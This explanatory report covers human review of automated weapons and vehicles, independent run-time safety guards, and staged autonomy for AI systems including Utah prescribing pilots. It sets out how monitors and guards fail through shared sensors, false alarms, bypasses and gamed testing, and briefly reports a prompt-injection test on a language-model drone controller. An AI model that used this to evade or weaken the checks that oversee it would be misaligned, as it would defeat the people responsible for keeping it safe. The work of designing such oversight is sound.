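On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil transponder code. But the crew told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

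The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traced both mistakes to people. One operator had left his equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner departed, and the equipment apparently picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another crew member kept reporting a falling altitude, although his own display would have shown it rising. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit what they expect.

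The captain's adviser on air threats passed on these reports without checking the screen in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The commander of the naval task force also agreed to the shot, but he had no usable live data link and knew only what the Vincennes crew told him.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the threat and deciding to fire, though he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. At least three people could have stopped the shot, but they were not independent checks because they all relied on the same two false reports. The investigating admiral thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computer.

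The investigation does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the case, in which Aegis identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. The system had the right altitude and transponder code, but a person had to decide what the aircraft was. The ship's large displays could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended finding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

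### Crews who learned to trust the software

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that its operators "were trained to trust the system's software".

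That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack. In the actual war, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft, which is consistent with two wrong engagements and nine right ones. The software had mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles, so operators needed to be ready to doubt its classifications.

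The crews had little practice at this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Giving officers formal authority to refuse does little if years of training have taught them not to use it.

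Besides trust in the software, the Defense Science Board blamed the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, which performed very poorly, and weak communications that could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to the software and displays as well as training.

### A driver with nothing to do

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver was behind the wheel to supervise the car and had the authority to brake.

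The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The driver was looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but the safety board also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when people supervise a machine that almost always works. The company had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and it seldom reviewed the recordings that would have shown a driver using a phone. The driver had only about one of the car's 5.6 seconds of warning. When an authority assesses how much time a supervisor has to stop an error, it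 should therefore count only the seconds in which a typical supervisor is watching.

### Gaza and the war with Iran

The accounts of the Vincennes, Patriot and Uber cases rest on official investigations. Much less is certain about recent AI-assisted targeting, and early accounts can be badly wrong even when they come from senior officials. In 1988 Crowe first announced that the Iranian airliner had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that investigators found it had been climbing inside the corridor.

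In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israel had used a program called Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They said they knew the list was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed this and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

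Later writers disagree about the report. Hehir states as fact that operators spent "mere seconds" on each target. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews are probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. No public investigation with access to the military's records has settled the matter.

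If the officers' account is accurate, reviewers had too little time and checked too little. At 20 seconds per name, a reviewer can approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. Checking only that the target is a man catches the errors in which the system has picked a woman, but a man listed by mistake would pass even if the reviewer spent longer on that check.

Hehir writes that American officials have confirmed that AI assisted with air strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. According to news reports, US Central Command relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude.

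The United States and Israel said they had hit 4,000 targets in the first four days, an average of one every 86 seconds. The reviews were not necessarily short, because 14 reviewers working around the clock could have spent 20 minutes on each target. But Hehir also mentions a reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in an hour. At that rate, 20-minute reviews would require 333 people working at once.

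The public record does not show how long reviewers took, how often they refused, or whether an AI system proposed the girls' school in Minab as a target. A reviewer who checked that target against the same outdated data would have found nothing wrong. Hehir writes that when journalists and others asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. An authority that wants to judge its reviewers later has to record what the system recommended, what the reviewer saw, what the reviewer decided and how long the decision took.

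### Remedies and how well they work

One inexpensive way to reduce over-reliance on the machine is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this helps. But in the experiments on drone strikes and on aircraft, participants always answered first, and many still changed their minds. Answering first may help more if reviewers also have to name the evidence that would justify changing their answer.

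Explanations do not reliably help a reviewer catch errors. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A paragraph on why the system classified a track as hostile may simply sound convincing. If the display instead shows the track's altitude over the last minute next to the flight plan for that route, the reviewer can compare the two in a few seconds.

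Adding false targets to a reviewer's queue gives the reviewer practice at catching errors and lets the authority measure how many the reviewer catches. Rare targets are easy to miss. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security services deal with this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The air defence authority could likewise add recordings of airliners, falsely marked as hostile, to the officer's queue.

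With a hundred seeded airliners a year, the authority would soon identify an officer who approves firing on one in ten, but it would need decades to show that an officer approves fewer than one in 1,000. Seeding may also lead an officer who suspects a test to refuse a shot at a real drone, and a fault could send a live missile towards a recorded airliner's position. The authority should physically disconnect the launcher during these tests, which means running them when another battery can cover the city.

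A second reviewer can prevent many more errors if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If each approves 8.3% of wrong requests, both approve only 0.7% of them, and expected deaths fall to 0.07 a year. A third reviewer would reduce them to about 0.006, within the authority's limit. But the Vincennes had several reviewers and no independent check. The second officer should therefore use different information, such as air traffic control's radar instead of the battery's, and should decide before hearing the first officer's opinion. Two officers who decide at the same time take no longer than one, but each drone occupies both of them.

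A reviewer's refusal rate is easy to measure but can mislead. Rumsfeld never refused a high-casualty strike, which looks suspicious, but his staff may have sent him only strong cases. Near the invented city, a perfect officer would refuse about one request in ten years and an officer who approved everything would refuse none, so nobody could tell from their records which was which. Requiring a minimum refusal rate would be worse, because officers could meet it by refusing shots at random. The useful figures are the share of false targets planted as tests that the officer refuses and the share of real drones that the officer wrongly lets through.

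The time needed for a proper review should determine how many cases a reviewer is given per hour. If reviewing a planned strike takes 20 minutes, one reviewer can handle three an hour, and the software should hold the fourth or send it to someone else. The evidence for such caps is mostly indirect. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied more on the AI when they had less time, but they did not test a cap. Planned strikes can usually wait for a reviewer, but the response to a drone raid cannot, so in air defence the cap works better as a staffing rule. If intelligence suggests that raids of five drones are likely and each officer can clear only one in the time available, the battery needs five officers, a longer-range radar to give them more time, or a narrow class of target at which the system may fire without an officer's approval.

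### Why keep a person who also makes mistakes

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues for human judgement by describing a time when his own failed. He recalls a long firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. He gave permission to fire, and his men shot at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded.

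Ramos thinks an AI that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. In his view, AI calculates probabilities from patterns and does not understand the scene, and more data or computing power will not change that.

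People err too, as Ramos's story illustrates. Elite soldiers with good equipment and several sources of information shot at the wrong place, and in 1988 a trained crew with correct data shot down an airliner. If a machine made fewer such mistakes in the same conditions, insisting on human judgement would lead to more deaths. Ramos gives no error rates for soldiers or software, so his account can't establish which is better at judging what is happening in a street.

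An officer can usually check an AI system's output, and the two together can do better than either alone if they make different mistakes. An officer who knows that a charter flight is running late, or that the airport has just changed its approach route, can catch an error the software makes because its training didn't cover that situation. Scharre recommends combining the two where possible, using automation for speed and reliability and people for flexibility in unfamiliar situations.

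Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in places with little clutter, including "structured airspace". The invented city has such airspace, with flight plans and fixed routes, but so did the Persian Gulf in 1988, when Iran Air 655 was shot down on a scheduled flight inside an established airway. Flight plans and routes protect an airliner only if whoever decides to fire, person or machine, checks them. An officer with 20 seconds to read a live feed from air traffic control could stop a wrong shot. If the officer saw only the system's output in that time, they could do little more than confirm it, and the authority should not count that approval as a safeguard when it calculates expected deaths.

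## Building automatic limits that do not depend on the AI

An officer who sees only the system's output cannot reliably stop a wrong shot, and people's attention lapses, as the safety driver's did in Tempe. The authority cannot rely on the system to stop itself either, because software that mistakes an airliner for a drone will also treat the shot as being within its rules. An automatic guard, which engineers verify separately, depends on neither the AI's judgement nor a person's attention.

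### Run-time assurance

Engineers call this method run-time assurance. They check what a complex program does while it runs and keep a simpler program ready to take over, instead of trying to prove in advance that the complex one will always behave well. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to a 1998 design called Simplex. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex main controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the range of flight conditions suited to the 747's control laws.

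The main written standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, from an American standards body. It applies to aircraft with a "complex function", meaning any component that nobody has verified to normal aviation standards. Machine-learning software is one example, and in an appendix the complex function is a human pilot. The designer surrounds it with four verified components:

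1. An input manager checks sensor data before the other components use it. It would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, for instance.
2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits.
3. A recovery function produces simple commands that keep the aircraft in a safe state.
4. A switch connects either the complex function or the recovery function to the controls, and never both.

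*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives the switching rule in two cases:

u_act = u_des, if the state predicted for the next time step lies in C_S

u_act = u_b, otherwise

Here u_des is the command from the AI, u_b is the command from the recovery function, and u_act is the command that reaches the controls. C_S is the safe set, which contains every state from which the recovery function can still keep the system within its bounds.

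The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure can no longer be avoided. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but cannot brake in time. According to *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guard must take over at the edge of the recoverable states, because inertia and delay make any later intervention useless. ASTM uses two limits. The guard takes over at the inner one, the "trigger threshold", and has failed if the aircraft crosses the outer one, the "predefined bounds".

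A guard works only where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. A delivery drone whose only recovery function is to land has no protection over a lake, however good its monitor is. Under the standard, its designer would have to either add another recovery function, such as turning back, or keep the drone away from lakes.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the guard must also meet the level of assurance the complex function would have needed. Engineers still have to prove just as much, but about a much smaller program. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the proof when the main controller changes, which is useful for AI models that developers update every few months. ASTM warns designers not to treat a guard as a substitute for a well-designed complex function.

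The 2021 DoD safety guide describes "deterministic checkpoints", where a program can take the operator's place. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can verify it. The checkpoint gives the AI a task, checks the resulting plan against the bounds and authorises the plan if it passes. If an operator must approve the plan, they also receive the result of the check. In the invented air defence system, a checkpoint could confirm that the target is flying low and slowly inside the permitted area, and that no earlier shot is still awaiting the officer's review.

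*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same switching design for controllers built on large general-purpose AI models.

### When a drone must turn back

Suppose a surveillance drone flies at 50 metres per second straight towards a boundary that it must not cross. It has fixed wings and cannot stop in the air, so its recovery is a level turn. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of such a turn as

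R = V² / (g tan φ)

where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle at which the aircraft banks. In a 45-degree bank the radius is 50² / 9.81, or about 255 metres.

The drone also keeps flying straight while the monitor reacts and the aircraft rolls into the turn. If this takes two seconds, and the designer adds a margin of 50 metres for navigation errors, the guard must take over at a distance of

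2V + R + 50 = 100 + 255 + 50 = 405 metres

| Speed | Bank angle | Turning radius | Distance at which the guard must take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 45° | 255 m | 405 m |
| 50 m/s | 30° | 441 m | 591 m |
| 100 m/s | 45° | 1,019 m | 1,269 m |

Doubling the speed quadruples the turning radius. If the designer set the guard to act at 300 metres in the first case, the drone would overshoot the boundary by 55 metres even if it turned perfectly.

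The calculation is only as accurate as the model it uses, and Singletary and colleagues' model leaves out wind. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would carry this drone about 105 metres farther before it turned away, which is twice the margin.

Their own guard, which they tested on a modified F-16, avoids an abrupt switch by blending the two commands:

u_act = (1 − λ) u_des + λ u_b

λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far inside the safe set and rises to 1 at the edge, where the recovery command takes over completely. In September 2024, test pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the guard completed all 14 test points. The g-force still exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft takes time to respond to a command. The pilots' attempts were a demanding test of the guard, but 14 test points are few.

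There is less evidence from drones under AI control. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) studied drones flown by language models. In one flight test, a script ordered a real aircraft to a target 30 metres outside its boundary. Software separate from the model rejected the order, and the aircraft held its position and then landed normally. In another, researchers inserted a malicious instruction into the model's input. The model refused and the aircraft never armed its motors, so that test did not show whether the separate software would have worked.

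### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force has used a guard of this kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a set buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

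In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student three times to recover, but the student could not hear. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

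The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. According to Air Combat Command, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure by autumn 2010. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

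A list of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, the cause of three-quarters of F-16 deaths. That success rate is extremely valuable to pilots, but it would not be enough near the invented city. If a guard blocked 98% of the wrong shots that would otherwise kill ten people a year, the rest would still kill 0.2 people a year, 20 times the authority's limit.

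The designers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. It therefore stays inactive during landing and refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery. To find out what counts as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

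Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a guard on a weapon, because the ground stays where the map shows it and pulling up is nearly always better than hitting it. A weapon's guard has to protect civilians, who move, and it may have no manoeuvre as good as pulling up.

### Limits on how far software may push

Software that can override a pilot can also crash the aircraft, so engineers set authority limits on how far, how fast and how often it may move a control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, these limits were too loose, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

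The aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The program followed fixed rules and was not an AI system.

Boeing first planned to let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was under high g-force. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would work at low speed, and dropped the g-force condition. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still used the 0.6-degree limit.

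The limit also applied to each activation separately. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back, MCAS could push it again five seconds after they stopped. The stabiliser could move just under five degrees nose-down, so two full activations could take it to the end of its range.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept correcting it until they lost control. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

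Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how many other alarms the same sensor fault would set off in the cockpit. Boeing had therefore relied on the pilots' attention as a safeguard in a situation that distracted them.

The redesign, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by too much. It allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and it limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser in total, so that pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch by pulling on the control column alone. These three limits would be just as useful if an AI model moved the stabiliser, because none of them depends on why the software issued the command.

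The designers of the Therac-25, a Canadian radiotherapy machine from the 1980s, removed independent limits that had worked. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or with X-rays made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in place. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, physical devices that prevented this whatever the software did. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer left much of this protection to conventional software that involved no AI.

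Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. In some of these accidents, an operator had corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds, and the software missed part of the change. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, reported in 1993 that the earlier Therac-20 contained the same software error. There, the error blew fuses but hurt no one, because hardware interlocks shut off the beam.

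Years of safe use of the older machine had therefore shown nothing about whether its software was safe without the interlocks. An AI system could likewise work well behind a guard and be unsafe without it. Before an authority removes a guard as unnecessary, it should check how many times the guard has intervened.

### When no safe state exists

A recovery function needs a safe state to reach, which DoD defines as a state that poses an acceptable level of risk in the system's current mode and environment. Armed weapons, for example, are unsafe during transport but count as safe when the system is engaging a target.

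Stopping is usually safe for a shuttle on a quiet campus, but it may not be on a motorway. A driver following at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 147 metres to stop. If the driver first sees a stationary car from 100 metres away, they hit it at more than 90 km/h.

*Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2025) combines an onboard monitor with a remote operator. In its example, a car on a German motorway, where the law forbids driving needlessly slowly, meets a vehicle that partly blocks its lane. The operator slows the car until it has passed the obstacle, then restores its autonomy. This requires a fast, reliable data link, so the car needs a fallback if the link fails. It could pull onto the hard shoulder if there is one, and otherwise slow down gradually with its hazard lights on.

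A fixed-wing aircraft can circle only until it runs out of fuel. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over populated areas. The operator loses the aircraft, and it could still hit someone on the ground, but far fewer people are at risk.

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires developers to show that a system remains sufficiently safe when it strays outside the conditions they designed it for. This includes defining a "minimum risk strategy" for those situations. Minimising risk is a more realistic aim for a missile, which cannot stop, circle for long or return.

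Suppose the invented system's interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target, flying over farmland for the first 12 seconds and over houses for the last eight. During the first 12 seconds, the guard can destroy the interceptor with little danger to anyone. After that, the debris could kill people in the houses. Destroying the interceptor would still be the better choice if the target turned out to be an airliner with 100 people aboard, but the choice would be less clear if the target's identity were uncertain.

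The authority has to rank the options beforehand, including what the missile does if it loses its radio link, because no one has time to do this once the missile is in flight. It should also put the strictest checks before launch, because until then the guard can stop the shot without dropping debris on anyone, although holding fire may still let a drone through.

### How guards fail

A guard gives little protection if it shares a sensor with the system it is checking. The hypothetical system's radar misclassified one airliner in 1,000, or about 100 a year, as low and slow. This cut the tolerable rate of wrong shots from one in 40,000 to about one in a million. A guard that took height and speed from the same radar would repeat all of those mistakes.

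Suppose instead that the guard uses air traffic control's radar, which makes the same mistake equally often but independently. The system may fire by itself only if both radars place the track in the low, slow class. Both will be wrong about one airliner in a million, or one every ten years, and the tolerable rate becomes

0.01 / (100 × 4 + 0.1 × 100) = about 1 in 41,000

The second radar restores nearly all the benefit of the boundary. If 1% of the errors had a common cause, such as unusual weather, about one airliner a year would get past both radars, and the tolerable rate would be about one in 51,000. That loss is modest but grows quickly as the radars share more of their errors.

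False alarms can lead people to switch off a guard or override it. In a study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots switch the system off. Therac-25 operators saw error messages so often that they learned to press a key and continue, and at least one patient received a second overdose that way.

An air defence crew might have good reason to bypass the guard. Suppose the classifier errs on one in 41,000 civil tracks that the system takes for low and slow. Without the second radar, expected deaths from wrong shots rise from 0.01 to about 0.25 a year. That is 25 times the authority's limit, but only a quarter of the harm that one missed drone does. If the guard's false alarms let through more than about one extra drone every four years, the guard causes more deaths than it prevents. The authority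 therefore has to test how often the guard blocks correct shots as thoroughly as it tests how often the guard stops wrong ones.

Being able to turn Auto GCAS off made pilots trust it more. A pilot who does so is mainly risking their own life, whereas an air defence crew would be risking the lives of airline passengers. A bypass on a weapon's guard should therefore require a second person and leave a record. (Who may restore a system's autonomy after a failure comes up in the next section.)

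A guard also adds parts that can break and that an enemy can attack. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a guard when a simple controller could do the whole job, or when engineers can test the main controller exhaustively.

The hardest limits to automate are those that depend on something no sensor can measure. An automatic guard can enforce a maximum height, a time limit or a number of shots, but it cannot enforce a rule against harming civilians without data on where they are. Similarly, a pharmacy's computer can block any dose above a fixed maximum, but it cannot detect that a doctor has prescribed a normal dose for the wrong patient.

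Where the real limit cannot be measured, the authority can use a cruder one that a guard can enforce. For example, it could fit a key that physically disconnects the launcher except during raids, although this would also block some safe and useful shots.

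## Extending autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures

The hypothetical air defence system now has a narrow boundary, a second radar and an automatic guard, but the officer still approves every shot. The authority would like to let the system fire by itself at low, slow tracks, where the authority will accept one wrong shot per 40,000 civil aircraft. Before giving permission, the authority has to find out whether the system meets that limit, without letting it shoot at anyone, and decide what would lead it to withdraw permission.

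### How many clean trials a step needs

Suppose a system makes an error with probability p on each occasion, and errors on different occasions are independent. The probability that it gets through n trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so

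p ≈ 3 / n

If a system makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher error rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of completing n trials without an error.

The air defence system needs 120,000 error-free trials on civil aircraft inside its boundary to support an error rate of one in 40,000. It needs 3 billion trials to support one in a billion, the tolerable rate if it may fire at all tracks. The radar detects only 100 civil aircraft a year inside the boundary and 100,000 in total, so collecting the trials on site would take 1,200 years for the first rate and 30,000 years for the second. If the authority also bans light aircraft from the low airspace, the tolerable rate inside the boundary becomes one in 4,000, which needs only 12,000 trials.

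If the system makes errors during the trials, it needs more of them:

| Errors seen | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 120,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 190,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 252,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 / n | 420,000 |

A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail the test. If its true error rate is one in 40,000, it has a 5% chance of getting through 120,000 trials without an error. At one in 400,000, the chance is 74%. A supplier can improve the odds of passing a borderline system by submitting one version after another. If 20 versions all have an error rate of one in 40,000, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The authority should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

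*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same mathematics to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

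That calculation assumes that the cars kill nobody. If they killed people as often as human drivers do, and the company wanted to measure the rate to within 20%, it would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so the company can learn something useful about those from a few million miles.

According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), it may be impossible to measure the safety of driverless cars accurately until large numbers of them are on the road. A fleet of 10,000 would cover 275 million miles in 46 days, but during that time other road users would share the road with cars not yet proven safe.

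Critics of this approach object that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In December 2025, a co-author of a reply to Kalra and Paddock wrote in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the useful question is how much more a company can claim after driving than it could before. Developers take many precautions, and these justify some confidence before the first mile.

The conclusion people should draw from error-free trials depends on how confident they were in the system beforehand. As a simplified example, suppose an air defence classifier has an error rate of either one in 40 million or one in 10,000, and it completes 30,000 trials without an error. Engineers who were 90% sure that it had the lower rate can now be 99.4% sure. Sceptics who thought there was only a 10% chance of this should now put the chance at 69%. The result might satisfy the engineers, but the sceptics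 should not accept the remaining 31% chance that the classifier has the higher error rate. The authority therefore has to examine the reasons for the engineers' initial confidence as closely as the trials.

### Trials that endanger nobody

Engineers can use simulation, recorded data or silent running to collect trials faster than the radar near the city allows. In silent running, a person does the work while the system makes decisions that have no effect.

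Simulation is the only one of these that could supply 3 billion trials. But a clean run in a simulator is evidence only about simulated aircraft. If one real airliner in a million flies through a flock of birds with a damaged transponder, and no programmer thought of that combination, the simulator will never produce it. Simulation is more useful for finding errors than for estimating how rare they are, because engineers can vary the height, weather and radar noise until the classifier fails.

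Recordings capture real noise and how real pilots fly. A busy airfield for light aircraft might supply 120,000 recordings in a year or two, but they may not all be independent trials. If they come from 1,200 aircraft that each flew 100 times, and the classifier's errors depend mostly on the aircraft's shape, the evidence is closer to 1,200 trials. The upper bound would then be one in 400 instead of one in 40,000. The engineers must also keep these recordings out of the training data and away from anyone who tunes the classifier, or the test will measure memorization.

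Silent running, in which the system makes judgments but cannot act on them, tests it against the actual radar, traffic and enemy. Its judgments are also easy to check afterwards. If an aircraft it marked as hostile landed at the airport ten minutes later, the system was wrong, whatever the officer thought at the time. Kalra and Paddock describe a variation for driverless cars, in which a test driver takes over before a likely failure and engineers later work out what the car would have done.

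Silent running is slow, however, and it leaves out the effects of the system's own actions. Once a real interceptor explodes, the radar picks up debris and nearby pilots change course. A system that has only run silently has never classified tracks under those conditions. The authority could reproduce some of these conditions by having the system fire at target drones over an empty range.

A sensible approach would be to use simulation to search for errors, recordings to estimate how often they occur, and then silent running to check that local traffic resembles the recordings. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers invented, and recommended rules that can change as evidence comes in.

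### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2026 Utah became a test case for extending the autonomy of medical AI in stages. A state office can temporarily waive specific rules so that a company can try an AI system under supervision.

*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne creams. In the first stage, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. In the second, which covers 500, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

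Under the rule of three, 100 cases without an error would support an error rate below 3%, and 500 would support one below 0.6%. Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, so some disagreements are likely even among the first 100. Samples this small can reveal a gross fault. They may be adequate here because the system can choose only from approved treatments and offers no pills, so few of its errors could do serious harm, but they would be far too small for a system prescribing a drug that can kill.

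The company Doctronic runs a pilot with more dangerous drugs. Its AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, including apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

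If all 1,250 reviews found no error, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.24%, or about one in 400. At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean 240 errors. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the first 250 requests in each group of medicines get this review. Counting by group is much safer, because 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets provide hardly any evidence about blood thinners.

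The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians can therefore disagree with the AI at most four times in the first stage and nine in the second. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run still has about a one in eight chance of passing the first stage.

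Doctronic's early results would have failed Legion's test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew in the first five months. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. This procedure could only raise the score, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved, so wrongly approved ones went undetected.

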